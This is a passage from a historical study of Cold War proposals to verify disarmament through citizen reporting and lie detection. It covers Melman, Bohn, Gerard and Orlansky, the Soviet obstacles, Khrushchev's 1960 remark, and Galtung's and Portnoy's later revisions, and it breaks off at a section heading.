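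Feld also saw a difficulty in deciding what to do with a lead. He thought that searching a country whose officials might be evading the agreement was partly a problem in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what an opponent does. One of his examples was whether inspectors who detected an evasion should tell the evaders or keep it secret. If the inspectorate rushes to a site after 54 flags, it may find the missiles before anyone moves them. If it waits and questions another 400 people, it can be surer that the alarm is real, but the government may notice this and start moving the missiles.

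### Gerard's "truth detection"

In *To prevent another world war*, Ralph Gerard (1961) of the University of Michigan's Mental Health Research Institute proposed using the polygraph on statesmen. All "key men" would take a lie-detector test whenever they spoke officially for their countries, in private negotiations or in public. Technicians from an opposing country or the United Nations would administer it. Gerard preferred to call this "truth detection" because a statesman could use it to show the world that he meant what he said.

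Bohn's inspectors would search a large group of people for hidden knowledge, but Gerard wanted to establish whether a particular leader was telling the truth, so he could not rely on Orlansky's argument about groups. At the error rates in the example above, an honest leader would have a 10 percent chance of failing each test. If he were tested on five statements and the errors were independent, he would have about a 41 percent chance of failing at least once. A lying leader would pass one time in five and could then cite the test as proof of his honesty.

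A president may also truthfully deny knowing about hidden missiles because his generals never told him about them. Gerard's test could help with a promise such as "we will not attack first", where the leader's intention is the main issue, but a leader who made that promise in good faith could change his mind after the test.

Gerard's *Truth Detection* (1962) was a chapter in *Preventing World War III*, co-edited by William Evan, who had run Melman's opinion poll. Several years later, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg came across a reference to it and wrote to ask Gerard what else had been published on the subject and whether the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency supported such work. Lederberg told Gerard that a newspaper column he had written in January 1967 was a parody of an administrative structure for making governments more credible.

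### Loyal officials and ignorant leaders

Orlansky was more interested in Bohn's scheme than in Gerard's because it might have military value, but he had serious doubts about it, including whether lie detection would work across cultures. People in different societies may disagree about when deception is acceptable, and a question asked through an interpreter may mean something different to the person answering. American examiners had mainly tested other Americans, so their experience did little to resolve this doubt.

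He also doubted that officials would show signs of deception when they misled foreigners in what they saw as their country's interest. An employee who has stolen money may feel guilty or fear punishment, but an official who conceals a missile programme may feel proud of it, and his government will reward him for keeping quiet. The evasion mentality would therefore weaken the test as well as the public's willingness to report. The test could still be of some use, because some officials would be afraid of exposing the programme by accident. But if loyalty reduced the share of officials who knew of the programme and were flagged by the test from 80 percent to 30, a sample of 400 would produce about 44 flags instead of 54, and the chance of crossing the threshold would fall from 70 percent to about 15.

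Orlansky's third objection was that leaders need not lie if their subordinates keep them ignorant. This seems to me the hardest to answer, because even a perfect test of sincerity can't reveal what leaders don't know.

 

In Weimar Germany, the army's leaders sometimes rearmed without telling the cabinet, so ministers could honestly have denied some of the rearmament. A government that expected interrogations could go further and give the secret work to people who were not on the inspectorate's list. Feld noticed a similar problem with keeping a census of specialists, because a scientist who went straight from university into a secret laboratory might never become known to his profession.

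This kind of secrecy also makes a missile programme harder to run, because the officials who control the money, materials and workplaces it needs cannot know what they are for. The commanders who would fire the missiles also have to learn about them eventually. Bohn's method could therefore make a large programme slower and clumsier even if the interrogations never exposed it.

A small conspiracy would be much harder to detect this way. If only 5 of the 1,000 officials know about it, a random sample of 400 has about a 92 percent chance of including at least one of them. But the expected number of flags is only 41.4, compared with 40 in an honest country, and no inspector could notice the difference. Portnoy imagined a few scientists and politicians assembling three or four nuclear warheads small enough to carry in suitcases. Sampling would be almost useless against such a group, but one volunteer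 from inside it could tell the inspectorate where to look.

### The research Orlansky wanted

Orlansky made no recommendation on whether the United States should adopt knowledge detection. He thought the Defense Department should improve lie detection mainly for its own security and criminal work, and that the same research would help show whether arms inspectors could use it. He wanted to raise annual funding for several years from about $100,000, the total for the studies he had found, to about $500,000.

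The money would pay for experiments with six to ten physiological measurements instead of the usual three, and for comparisons of examiners working independently on the same cases. Agencies would also have to start keeping proper records. Orlansky had found evidence that some people could learn to distort their results, and he wanted to know how serious the problem was. For arms control, he proposed studies of standard questions, perhaps on tape, and of interrogation across different languages, cultures and political loyalties.

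These last studies would have mattered most to Bohn's proposal and were the hardest to do. Orlansky mentioned that better foreign-language tests could help screen refugees from Cuba, East Germany and North Vietnam. Testing them could have shown whether the questions still worked in translation. But refugees had already broken with their governments, so their reactions would have revealed little about how a loyal official would react.

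## Could it have worked in the Soviet Union?

Melman conceded that his scheme might be of little use in the Soviet Union. If people there still could not speak freely, inspection would have to rest "almost entirely upon monitoring by the inspectorate".

Melman took up this question when discussing Evan's poll, which had not reached any communist country. He thought Soviet answers would be far harder to interpret than Western ones, because a poll is informative about political behaviour only if people can voice their own opinions on public affairs, think of politics as open to individuals, and criticise the government without fearing serious reprisals. From what he knew of the Soviet system, these conditions existed "at best, to only a rather limited degree". An informant would need the same freedoms, and much more courage than someone answering a poll.

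This is a large concession, because Melman had brought in citizens when he doubted that checks on factories and materials could defeat a well-supported conspiracy. In the Soviet Union, inspectors would have to rely on those checks, and workers had no independent unions to help them if a manager told them to keep quiet. Melman also mentioned in a footnote that the armed forces of large countries included many people with industrial skills, and that a government could use military discipline to run secret production. A plant staffed by soldiers would have few civilians who might report it.

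The treaty's terms would have been the same everywhere, but an American worker could have used them much more safely than a Soviet one. A cheating American government would therefore have been more likely to be exposed than a cheating Soviet one. American opponents of the treaty could have called it one-sided for that reason, even if they accepted everything Melman wrote about their own country.

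Melman hoped that the inspectorate might itself change Soviet conditions. He thought its repeated invitations could help to create "an environment in which such cooperation could become a reality". A worker who heard the invitation on state radio every week for ten years might start to believe that the government meant it. But the inspectorate would need informants most in the first years, when the main worry would be weapons hidden before the treaty took effect.

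### Law, secrecy and the party

A Soviet machinist who wrote to the inspectorate about suspicious gyroscope parts would have risked much more than his American counterpart. Under the Russian republic's criminal code of 1960, giving a state secret to a foreign state was treason, which carried ten to fifteen years in prison or death. The code's definition of espionage also covered passing secrets to foreign organisations, so the inspectorate's international status would probably not have protected him. Soviet law also punished people who knew of treason and failed to report it, so a friend he asked for advice would have had a legal duty to report him.

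A treaty could have required the Soviet government to change these laws. The University of Wisconsin Law School gave the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency a study of the legal problems, *Legal aspects of verification in the Soviet Union* (1967). Portnoy, who cited it under the name Zile, took from it that the Communist Party's internal discipline stood above state law. Even if the secrecy laws had been repealed, the party could still have punished a member who wrote to the inspectorate. Portnoy thought informal pressure would be especially effective in a country where party and state were so closely involved in everyday life. An informant might lose a promotion or his place on a housing list, and the inspectorate would struggle to prove why.

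Helping informants move abroad would also have been harder. Under the criminal code, fleeing the country was treason, and the secret police tightly controlled travel and the border regions. They also kept foreigners out of many cities and districts. The unrestricted access Melman demanded would have opened those places to inspectors, but it would not have undone the effect of years of posters and films urging people to guard state secrets.

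Soviet workers might also have known too little about what they were making to recognize a violation. Arthur Dean, an American disarmament negotiator, wrote in a 1966 book that the Soviet authorities gave out information on a narrow "need to know" basis, and he thought even high officials received only part of it. Melman had worried about American workers who did not know what their parts were for, and Dean's account suggests that this problem would have been worse in the Soviet Union. The inspectorate's broadcasts could have helped by describing suspicious parts, but a worker who had never seen the rest of the machine would still have had to guess.

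Alexander Dallin and others at Columbia studied Soviet attitudes to disarmament for the same American agency. A short summary by Columbia's Russian Institute, *The Soviet Union, arms control, and disarmament* (1964), came out alongside a full-length book. Portnoy cited Dallin's book for two objections to inspection by the people: a closed society would find the scheme politically unacceptable, and fear of retaliation would keep too many people from cooperating.

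Portnoy also cited Dallin, who attributed Soviet secrecy partly to fear that the West might strike first. This makes sense for 1960, when the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles and secrecy helped hide how few there were and where they were. Portnoy argued that by 1971 satellites and missile submarines had made this kind of secrecy obsolete for both sides. He may have been right about the military motive, but secrecy also helped the party control the Soviet population, and satellites did not weaken that motive.

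### Bowen's "weak links"

Bowen (1963), in *Soviet Research and Development*, was more hopeful about informants. He worked for the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, and according to Portnoy he pointed out that even the German V-2, a fairly simple rocket, had more than 80,000 parts. That is several times Melman's figure for a much larger missile, so the two men presumably counted differently. Bowen still reached much the same conclusion as Melman, that making missiles took thousands of people and no government could keep every potential informant out.

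He also thought that foreign inspectors could not visit every building that might house weapons research or production, especially in a state-run economy. The inspectorate would therefore need informants more in the Soviet Union than in the United States. This is a good argument for wanting Soviet informants, but it doesn't make them more likely to come forward.

Bowen thought that some researchers, especially in basic science, felt they were pursuing their own interests or those of a worldwide scientific community, and so considered themselves somewhat independent of the authorities. He added that the idea of such a community was also a Marxist one. He expected at least a few of the more idealistic researchers to be "weak links in any vast secret development effort". He made exceptions for scientists who were too afraid of punishment and for those whom the government had picked for their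 fanatical patriotism or hatred of foreigners, though he thought such fanatics were seldom creative.

The first exception leaves most of the sceptics' case standing, since their main reason for doubting the scheme was that people would fear punishment. The second is doubtful, because a scientist need not be a fanatic to keep a secret. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, believed at the time that his country needed it. He later openly defied the government over human rights and suffered greatly for it, but he still kept its weapons secrets. He might have felt differently if a treaty had made disclosure lawful. Creative people also matter less once a weapon works, because ordinary engineers can build more copies.

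Bowen and Dean could both have been right about Soviet industry, since a project can employ thousands of people even if few of them understand it. The scheme's prospects depended on how many people understood such a project, and neither Bowen nor Dean had a figure for that.

Portnoy cited both Bowen and Pool for the bolder claim that an autocracy is likely to produce many more informants than a Western country, presumably because more people there would have a grievance against the government. Portnoy added that the Soviet Union had a strong tradition of involving ordinary people in law enforcement, for example through "comrades' courts" in workplaces and volunteer patrols called people's guards. Soviet citizens were used to being asked to report on one another, but they reported to the state, and that would have made a would-be informant wary of his colleagues. A person with a grievance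 might also send the inspectorate a false accusation against his boss.

Neither side had direct evidence of what Soviet workers would do. The sceptics could at least point to existing laws and restrictions, while Bowen reasoned from the number of parts in a rocket and a general view of what scientists are like. Portnoy wrote that there was "no reason to assume" that the Soviet people would be less favourable to the scheme than those in Evan's poll, but Melman had already given several reasons. Even if the Soviet people were just as favourable, fewer of them might dare to act.

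Two later cases give a better idea of whether inspection by the people could have worked in the Soviet Union. In August 1960 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, handed two American students in Moscow a letter for their embassy. Western intelligence officers did not meet him until April 1961. He then gave them thousands of photographs of secret documents, many about missiles, before the KGB arrested him in 1962. The Soviet authorities executed him the following year. An inspectorate with a public address could have saved him months of trying to make contact, but he would still have needed a way out of the country.

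The other case is much closer to what Melman had in mind. From the 1970s the Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme in violation of the 1972 convention that banned such weapons. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. Western governments had suspicions, but they got their first detailed account from a senior insider only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. A defector did expose the programme, as Melman had predicted, but only after about fifteen years. The convention had no inspectorate to invite or protect informants, so Melman's scheme might have brought somebody forward sooner. Still, the long silence suggests that a large workforce was much less of a safeguard in the Soviet Union than he and Bowen supposed.

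### Khrushchev's answer

All of this assumes that the Soviet government would have let its citizens report. In September 1960 Khrushchev said publicly that it would.

Khrushchev was in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. On 26 September the industrialist Cyrus Eaton, who had recently received the Lenin Peace Prize, gave a lunch for him at the Biltmore Hotel, with business people and public figures from the United States and Canada. A photograph on Google Arts & Culture shows the two men at the table. According to its caption, demonstrators outside accused Eaton of treason for entertaining the Soviet leader. The caption dates the lunch to 30 September, but that must be wrong, because *The New York Times* reported Khrushchev's answer on the 27th.

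A Soviet edition of Khrushchev's speeches identifies the questioner only as "Dr. Hill". *The New York Times*, which Portnoy quoted, called him a scientist. Hill supported the Soviet proposals for general and complete disarmament, but pointed out that violations were possible in the remote regions of vast countries. He asked how Khrushchev would react to the idea of the population reporting suspected violations to an international agency.

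The two versions of Khrushchev's answer differ slightly. In the Soviet text, he solemnly declares on behalf of his government that "we welcome" everything Hill has said and that he can "undersign" it. In the newspaper's version, he accepts it all and is ready to sign such a proposal "at any time". The audience applauded at length, and the lunch ended without anybody asking how the scheme would work.

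The promise was easy to make because "all that Dr. Hill has said" included praise for Khrushchev's own disarmament plan. Khrushchev was also in a mood to sign agreements. A few minutes earlier, when somebody asked about cooperating with Canada in selling ore, he had offered an agreement and asked whether to sign it "now or later". When people called out "Now!", he said that he was willing.

The offer also depended on a condition that Western governments had long resisted. In his speech at the lunch, Khrushchev said that the two sides must first agree on general and complete disarmament, and would then easily settle the question of control. He said they would get nowhere if they talked only about control. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted in a 1960 newsletter that the plan he had brought to the General Assembly was the same one the Soviet side had put forward in June. Khrushchev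 was less forthcoming in private. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the British foreign secretary, Lord Home, said that Prime Minister Harold Macmillan had tried to draw Khrushchev into discussing controls and inspection, but Khrushchev had "shied away".

Szilard met Khrushchev on 5 October, nine days after the lunch, and they discussed whether the Soviet Union would create conditions in which Americans could rely on its citizens, particularly scientists and engineers, to report violations. In December Szilard had long private conversations on the subject in Moscow and came away convinced that the Soviet government would give the idea serious consideration. His claim was more cautious than Khrushchev's at the lunch. Szilard was an enthusiast for the scheme, but he based his claim on much longer discussions.

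Szilard was less sure that the government could create those conditions even if it wanted to. In the appeal he had suggested for an American president, the president would blame any hidden weapons on over-zealous officials. If a Soviet leader said the same, Szilard thought, people "might not know what to make of this", because they would find it hard to believe that any agency had acted against the government's orders. Some might well have suspected a test of their loyalty. Szilard had not reached a final conclusion when he wrote in 1961, but he expected further study to produce a favourable one.

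No Soviet negotiating proposal seems to have followed. Portnoy consulted a 1968 book by Wainhouse that was meant to cover every verification procedure governments had discussed in disarmament talks since the Second World War, and found "no hint of inspection by the people". The book could have omitted a proposal, but probably not one that the Soviet Union pressed seriously. Western governments apparently didn't test Khrushchev's offer either. Portnoy thought proposing the scheme might be the only accurate way to find out how the Soviet side would respond.

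*Verification* (Kokeyev and Androsov, 2023) traces Soviet policy on verification back to the early 1920s. Kokeyev and Androsov wrote the study as Soviet foreign ministry officials, and UNIDIR has since put it online. Its foreword describes a dramatic change after 1985. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors visited Soviet missile bases and kept watch outside a missile factory, but the treaty gave Soviet citizens no part in the checking.

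## How did Western specialists receive the proposals?

American specialists generally welcomed Melman's book and agreed that inspectors should try to learn from people as well as from factories. They were much less willing to let a country's safety depend on what inspectors learned from people.

### The book as a whole

Melman's book may have sold well enough to need reprinting within months. The catalogue of the Institute for Contemporary History in Munich lists a second printing dated 1958, though that could be the copyright date.

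In his autumn 1960 survey for *Daedalus*, Feld called the book the most comprehensive published study of inspection techniques. He thought a critic could fairly question whether some of the controls suited the state of international relations at the time. A critic could also point to the differences between American and Russian society, or ask for more attention to how the controls affected one another. Feld still considered the book "a bold and imaginative first attempt" and a major contribution, especially because it drew attention to non-physical inspection.

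Feld also noticed that the main finding depended heavily on citizens. In his reading, Melman claimed that a combination of techniques could make the chance of a significant evasion negligible, but only if inspection by the people succeeded. Melman himself claimed only that evasion could be made extremely difficult. The condition still seems right, although Melman left citizens out of his closing summary. If so, the book's conclusion is only as strong as the evidence that people would report violations, and Feld called the existing studies of that question "very preliminary".

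Christopher Wright, who compiled the bibliography for the same issue of *Daedalus*, listed the book among seven works on techniques of control. He called it the first major published assessment of what inspection systems could and could not do technically. He reported Melman's conclusion that workable systems were possible but did not say whether he agreed.

This praise came from a small group of connected specialists. Brennan, the guest editor of the *Daedalus* issue, and Fox, who sat on its editorial board, had both contributed to Melman's book. The editors thanked Bohn and Henkin, among others, for special help. Feld had no part in the book, but his survey drew on a study he had just written with Brennan and three others.

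Cory mostly used the book as a reference. Three of the sixteen notes in *International Inspection* cite it, and one of them uses the survey of Columbia teachers as evidence that an inspectorate could find staff. He also quoted the companion volume, in which Henkin found "an air of unreality, redolent of Utopia" in any discussion that assumed foreigners could freely enter American military installations. Henkin had concluded that the Constitution posed no major barrier to inspection, so his doubt was about whether a government would ever agree to it.

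### Feld and Wiesner on inspecting people

Feld treated citizen reporting as a research problem. He wanted to know how far people already felt loyalties beyond their own nation, and whether those loyalties could grow. He also saw a need for a safe way to get information out of a tightly controlled country and a way to judge whether it was true.

He added a method that Melman had not proposed, an international intelligence network belonging to the control system itself. He thought any comprehensive system would probably need one, although nobody had experience of using one to enforce a treaty. This could have made things worse for volunteers, because a worker who wrote to an inspectorate that employed spies would find it harder to argue that his letter wasn't espionage.

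Wiesner gave the subject one short paragraph in a 36-page essay for *Daedalus*. After several pages on inspecting things, he wrote that it was also possible to "inspect" people, and mentioned newspaper campaigns, rewards, interrogation and lie detectors. He thought psychological inspection looked important but that nobody had examined it carefully. But he planned to have inspectors question the people who made and operated missiles, as one of several ways to check a government's declaration.

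Wiesner was more cautious about hidden nuclear weapons, for which he gave the same range as Feld, 50 to 500 large bombs. He hoped that psychological inspection could reduce this number considerably, but thought it "premature to count on this". He wanted each side to keep a small nuclear force until inspectors had earned more confidence.

Wiesner's reasoning explains why he could do without informants. He estimated that if each side kept 200 missiles in underground concrete shelters, an attacker whose missiles had a median error of one mile would need 1,000 of them for a 90 percent chance of reducing the other side's force to ten. Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. If each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target, firing four at every shelter leaves 1 in 16 standing, or about 12 of the 200. Firing five at every shelter, or 1,000 in all, leaves about six.

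Melman had worried about a secret force of 200 to 400 missiles because that many could devastate a disarmed country. Against a country that still had 200 protected missiles, a cheater would need several times as many, and Wiesner thought even a modest inspection effort would detect a force that large.

He warned that such calculations depended heavily on the missiles' accuracy. If each missile had an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, firing two at every shelter would leave only eight of the 200 intact. The attacker would then need 400 missiles, which is again within Melman's range.

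Wiesner also applied something like Melman's one-defector argument to physical searches. Inspectors needed to find only one hidden missile to expose the violation. If a government hides 50 missiles in 50 unrelated places and inspectors thoroughly search a random 5 percent of the country, they have about a 92 percent chance of finding at least one. If it puts all 50 in the same cavern, the chance falls to 5 percent. An evader could therefore defeat the search by concentrating the missiles, much as he could defeat informants by sharing the secret with only a few loyal people.

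Both men thought non-physical inspection was better suited to detecting secret research. Feld pointed out that no inspector could know what an unknown weapon would look like. He thought the most promising approach was to keep track of what leading specialists were doing. Wiesner expected psychological inspection to be particularly useful here, provided that governments had agreed to forbid all secret research.

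### Pool's case for publicity

In his *Daedalus* essay, Pool made the more ambitious argument that an arms agreement should deliberately use propaganda as a means of control. He credited the phrase "psychological inspection" to Bohn and did not mention Melman, though his argument suits Melman's scheme better because it concerns the whole population.

Pool began by arguing that no inspection scheme was likely to work against a "unitedly hostile populace" determined to deceive the inspectors and protect its government. He compared this with guerrilla warfare, in which even a small band can survive if the population hides it, but not without at least passive support. Melman had drawn much the same lesson from Palestine.

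Pool then argued that any secret programme large enough to win a nuclear war would involve many people in unusual work, which still more people would notice. Anything that led some of them to side with the inspectors would make cheating riskier. He thought the most effective step would be for a country's own leaders to tell people repeatedly that they had a duty to cooperate.

If Khrushchev regularly lectured the Soviet people on this duty, and Soviet law and party resolutions repeated it, some of the officials and technicians needed for a secret programme might not realise that the speeches were only for show. The programme's organisers could explain this to them privately, but everyone they told would then know that the leadership was lying.

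Pool's propaganda was therefore aimed only partly at the public. Its main purpose was "to commit the propagandizing governments themselves" to the controls and make it harder for them to cheat. Melman, by contrast, wanted the inspectorate to address the public so that people would send it reports. Pool's method could have some effect even if nobody reported anything, because the organisers of any cheating would have to plan around people who believed what their leaders had told them.

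Pool illustrated this with a recent American exhibition of consumer goods in Moscow. Soviet propagandists replied that their own citizens had the same things, and opened a rival display of cars, televisions and housing at the entrance. Pool thought the important result was that the Soviet government had encouraged its own people to expect more consumer goods, which added to the pressure on military production. He thought that what Russians learned about daily life in America did not matter much.

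He thought a Soviet government that campaigned for disarmament abroad would likewise find it hard not to popularise the idea at home, and then hard to reject effective controls. Soviet public statements were especially binding because officials treated articles in the party newspaper *Pravda* as instructions.

Pool accepted that propaganda could trap Americans too. He complained that the United States had let the Soviet side present disarmament as a way to save money. He expected proper control to be expensive, with highly paid inspectors living in remote places, and thought Americans should be willing to pay for it.

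He was also unusually hopeful about Soviet citizens. He thought that without "vigorous terror" they would be at least as likely to cooperate with foreign inspectors as people in a free country, though no inspectorate could guarantee the absence of terror. Visitors had met Russians who slipped unsigned notes into their hands and called the government "they". Pool believed that such people loved their country but distrusted the authorities. Portnoy later attributed a stronger claim to him, that an autocracy would probably produce many more informants than the West.

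The Moscow exhibition shows that a government may respond to foreign propaganda, but not that it will keep a promise it makes in response. Pool acknowledged that public promises were no assurance against deception, and he called his picture of Khrushchev's lectures "fantastic". But he argued that partial steps would still help, because each public statement in favour of inspection would make a violation slightly harder to organise, even if no treaty required it.

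His argument works best for large programmes that need many ordinary workers. A government that wanted to hide a few finished warheads could give the job to people who had never believed the speeches.

### Loyalty and feasibility

Cory raised the most basic objection to citizen reporting. In *International Inspection* he wrote that rewarding people for reporting violations conflicted with national definitions of loyalty and treason. He wrongly thought that Melman had offered rewards in 1958, but an unpaid duty to report would have created the same conflict.

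A treaty could remove the legal part of the problem by making such reports lawful. Melman hoped to address the rest by developing "allegiances that cross national boundaries", which would weaken the nationalist appeals of anyone organising an evasion. Bohn seems to have relied more on self-interest. Portnoy cites his view that people would cooperate if they saw the agreement as good for their country and themselves. As with Szilard's patriotic appeal, people wouldn't have to put another loyalty above the nation.

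A second objection was that the methods might not work, especially in the Soviet Union. Melman and Bohn both answered that they were offering additions to physical inspection. RAND's summary of Bohn's 1960 paper calls the approach promising partly because inspectors could apply it to many of the activities a treaty might limit.

But this answer is weakest on the problem specialists most wanted help with, which was finding weapons hidden before a treaty takes effect. If physical inspection cannot find them, informants and interrogators have little physical evidence to supplement and must find most of the evidence themselves.

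Fox defended Melman's view that inspection did not have to be perfect. In *Daedalus* he argued that relying on one's own weapons was risky too, so governments should ask whether a control scheme removed more risk than it added. He suspected this comparison was slightly biased against new schemes, because their risks were harder to calculate. He also thought trust between the two sides would result from arms control and need not come first. These are good replies to someone who demands certainty, but they don't answer someone who thinks few informants would come forward and so expects the scheme to remove very little risk.

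### False alarms

Feld had asked how an inspectorate would judge the information it received. He also warned in *Daedalus* that a more elaborate control system would have more potential sources of friction and could increase the tension it was meant to reduce.

Portnoy later described two ways this could happen with citizens' reports. A large number of false reports might make the inspectorate slower and less alert, and a government could deliberately send some of them to hide a real violation. A steady flow of ambiguous reports might cause repeated international crises. He noted that Bohn had recognised these problems but that no advocate of the scheme had tried to solve them.

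Mistaken reports could easily overwhelm the inspectorate. In a country of 100 million adults, if 1 in 20,000 reports something innocent as a violation each year, the inspectorate will receive 5,000 mistaken letters. If it can make 250 surprise visits a year and cannot tell true letters from mistaken ones, a single true letter has only about a 5 percent chance of leading to a visit. Five independent letters about the same factory should stand out, but only if the staff compare them.

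Melman's plan to describe the signs of a violation to the public might have made the letters more accurate, and it would also have encouraged more people to write. He did not say how the inspectorate should sort the letters.

### Would governments have accepted it?

Finkelstein (1962), a vice-president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explained in *Arms inspection* why any intrusive scheme was likely to meet resistance. He thought that much progress in disarmament would require substantial invasions of national sovereignty and secrecy. Soviet leaders depended on secrecy for both their military strength and their system of government. The West was therefore asking them to let that system change in exchange for disarmament, and he was not surprised that they were in no hurry to agree.

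Finkelstein thought the problem extended beyond communist countries. Americans might object to inspectors who could learn industrial and commercial secrets, and other countries had been reluctant to accept International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards.

His argument applies especially to inspection by the people. A government can watch foreign inspectors at a missile factory and eventually send them home. Melman wanted the government to help teach its own citizens to report to outsiders, and they would remember what they had been taught after the inspectors left.

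Finkelstein also questioned the common assumption that inspection had to be multilateral. According to the preface, he thought reciprocal inspection, in which each side's own staff inspected the other, would be easier to start. This would have made citizen reporting harder to defend, because a Soviet worker's letter to American inspectors would look much more like treason than a letter to an international body, which he might persuade himself served humanity.

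Melman had no real answer to the problem of political acceptance, because he had assumed from the start that governments wanted the treaty. Pool's answer was that competition for public approval could gradually push governments towards inspection. Western governments had a chance to try this when Khrushchev publicly accepted citizen reporting.

### A considerable stir?

Portnoy wrote in 1971 that the idea had caused "a considerable stir" among people interested in arms control, and that politicians and academics had since almost completely ignored it.

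The first part is fair if it refers to a few dozen specialists. As evidence of the proposals that followed, Portnoy cited Tom Slick's *Permanent Peace* (1958), the 1960 edition of Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn's *World Peace Through World Law*, and Szilard's story about dolphins. Slick's book came out the same year as Melman's, so it may not have been a response to it. The *Daedalus* issue is better evidence, because Feld, Wiesner and Pool all discussed inspecting people in a collection that its editor called a handbook on arms control. The Pentagon was also interested enough to have Orlansky assess lie detection.

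The second part of Portnoy's claim is too strong. Academics were still writing about the subject, though mostly in a few pages of works on other topics. Portnoy's own footnotes cite discussions by Bowen in 1963, Dallin in 1964, James Dougherty in 1966 and Galtung in 1967.

His statement is more accurate about negotiators, who do not seem to have taken up the idea. He also quoted a 1970 article by Herbert Scoville that divided verification into "national" methods, which a country could use from outside, and on-site inspection by foreigners. Letters from citizens don't fit easily into either category.

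### Why interest faded

Specialists had given reasons for doubting the proposals, but the explanation for their later neglect is partly inference.

Money was probably part of the reason. Finkelstein reported that the largest American research investment in arms control was Project Vela, the Defense Department's programme to detect nuclear tests, which had a one-year budget of $60 million. Orlansky wanted $500,000 a year for lie-detection research, less than 1 percent of that. Senator Hubert Humphrey, who chaired the Senate's disarmament subcommittee, wrote in *Daedalus* that he had tried four times in one session of Congress to get money for special arms-control studies. He failed each time, partly because the administration gave him almost no support. Feld therefore had little chance of getting the research he wanted on his questions about citizens.

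The agreements that governments reached also gave informants no role. The 1963 test-ban treaty covered explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor with its own instruments. It allowed tests underground, where detection was hardest, and created no inspectorate or other international office to which a Soviet or American citizen could report a violation.

Ideas about security were changing too. Melman had studied a world in which nobody was allowed to make major weapons and a few hundred hidden missiles could therefore be decisive. Many of the *Daedalus* writers were more interested in making the existing balance safer. If both sides kept protected missiles, as Wiesner proposed, a small hidden force would matter less, and so would the people who might reveal it. Melman also attacked arms control in public that same year, which is unlikely to have encouraged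 its supporters to promote his scheme.

Satellites then gave governments a way to look for weapons without asking permission. Feld described them in 1960 as "looming on the horizon". By 1971, Portnoy thought hiding missile deployments from them was virtually impossible. Satellites could not show what was happening inside a laboratory or factory, where he thought informants would be most useful, or how many warheads a missile carried. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads.

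## How did later writers try to repair the scheme?

In 1971 Portnoy tried to solve the two problems he thought earlier advocates of inspection by the people had not resolved: large numbers of false reports and repeated crises over ambiguous ones.

A cheating government could easily plant false reports. Its agents might send detailed letters about a hundred innocent factories, and the inspectors would find nothing at the first few dozen. By the time a real worker wrote in, the staff would have learned to put such letters aside. The government could also send in a false accusation about its own secret factory, so that inspectors looked for the wrong thing and left satisfied.

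### A radio in every household

In "Popular Inspection of Disarmament Processes" (1967), the peace researcher Johan Galtung reported his survey of Norwegians and considered how a reporting system might work. He called on fellow scientists to design "a free transistor sender and receiver" for every household, tuned to the international authority's wavelength. He later reprinted the article in the second volume of his *Essays in Peace Research*.

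A radio has some advantages over a letter. The staff could question an informant at once, which would help them spot honest mistakes, and nobody would look suspicious for owning a set that all his neighbours had. But police with direction-finding equipment could trace a transmission to the informant's house, and a government could jam a wavelength that everybody knew. The inspectorate would notice the jamming and could treat it as a sign of bad faith, but the Soviet Union had openly jammed Western broadcasts for years despite the criticism.

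The radios would also have led to even more false reports, because using one at home is easier than writing a letter. The effort of writing probably discourages people who have only a vague suspicion. This is another argument for reporting by mail, which Portnoy preferred.

Galtung thought that legal habits of mind dominated disarmament talks and gave negotiators a false sense of being able to communicate. He thought they understood each other too well and so overlooked major possibilities. He saw inspection by the people as one way to get beyond those habits, along with unilateral steps and tacit agreements. Portnoy, writing in a law journal, looked instead for a better legal procedure.

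### Portnoy's four conditions

Portnoy thought that a reporting scheme could succeed only if it met four conditions, similar to a list that Galtung had drawn up:

1. Enough people are willing to report violations.
2. They have a safe and convenient way to do so.
3. They are likely to learn of a violation and recognise it.
4. The authority that receives the reports can find out whether they are true.

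He expected the first to be the hardest to establish. Since he doubted that rewards or penalties would do much, he relied on people seeing the treaty as good for their country and for their own survival.

The third condition depends on how many weapons a treaty allows. Portnoy considered an agreement that froze each side at something over 1,000 missile launchers on land and 500 under water. Neither country could add enough weapons to upset that balance without many thousands of its citizens knowing. But if a treaty abolished nuclear weapons, a small group could gain an advantage with three or four warheads. Portnoy therefore thought that citizens could help most with a limited agreement, whereas Melman had designed his scheme for a ban on all major weapons.

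To help people recognise violations, Portnoy suggested that the authority advertise in technical journals, which would reach engineers more directly than Melman's radio broadcasts. He also proposed letting governments veto what the authority told their citizens, so that nobody could use the scheme to spread other political ideas. The veto might have made the scheme easier to accept, but a cheating government could have used it to block a description of the very parts it was making. The authority could have treated a suspicious veto as evidence, but governments could always have said they were protecting a lawful secret.

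Portnoy, like Pool, expected the scheme's publicity to weaken the public support that evasion needed, and he thought this effect might matter more than detection. For detection, the advantage of informants was early notice. Portnoy divided a weapon's development into research, testing, production and deployment. Satellites and other instruments worked best on testing and deployment, whereas informants were most likely to see research and production. An early warning would give the other side more time to respond, which would reduce the gain from cheating and allow milder sanctions. It would also let negotiators discuss a new weapon before a government had spent billions on it and become reluctant to give it up.

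### Lessons from a human rights commission

Portnoy modeled the fourth condition on the European Commission of Human Rights, which received individuals' complaints against their governments. Since 1953 it had received over 4,600 applications. It had rejected about 4,400, or 95 percent, without asking the government to comment, and about 150 more after hearing from the government. Of the 53 that remained, 39 raised the same issue, and only about 18 cases went on to the Committee of Ministers or the European Court.

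These figures show that an international body can deal with thousands of complaints while raising only a few with governments. But the Commission could often reject an application on legal grounds just by reading the papers. An applicant had to try his own country's courts first and then apply within six months of their final decision. The inspectorate can't reject a letter about suspicious gyroscope parts this way, because it has to find out whether the letter is true. The Commission also could not consider anonymous applications, which might be the only kind a frightened worker would send.

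An inspectorate might also receive thousands of mistaken letters from one large country, whereas the Commission had averaged fewer than 300 applications a year.

### Can a rival be a fair judge?

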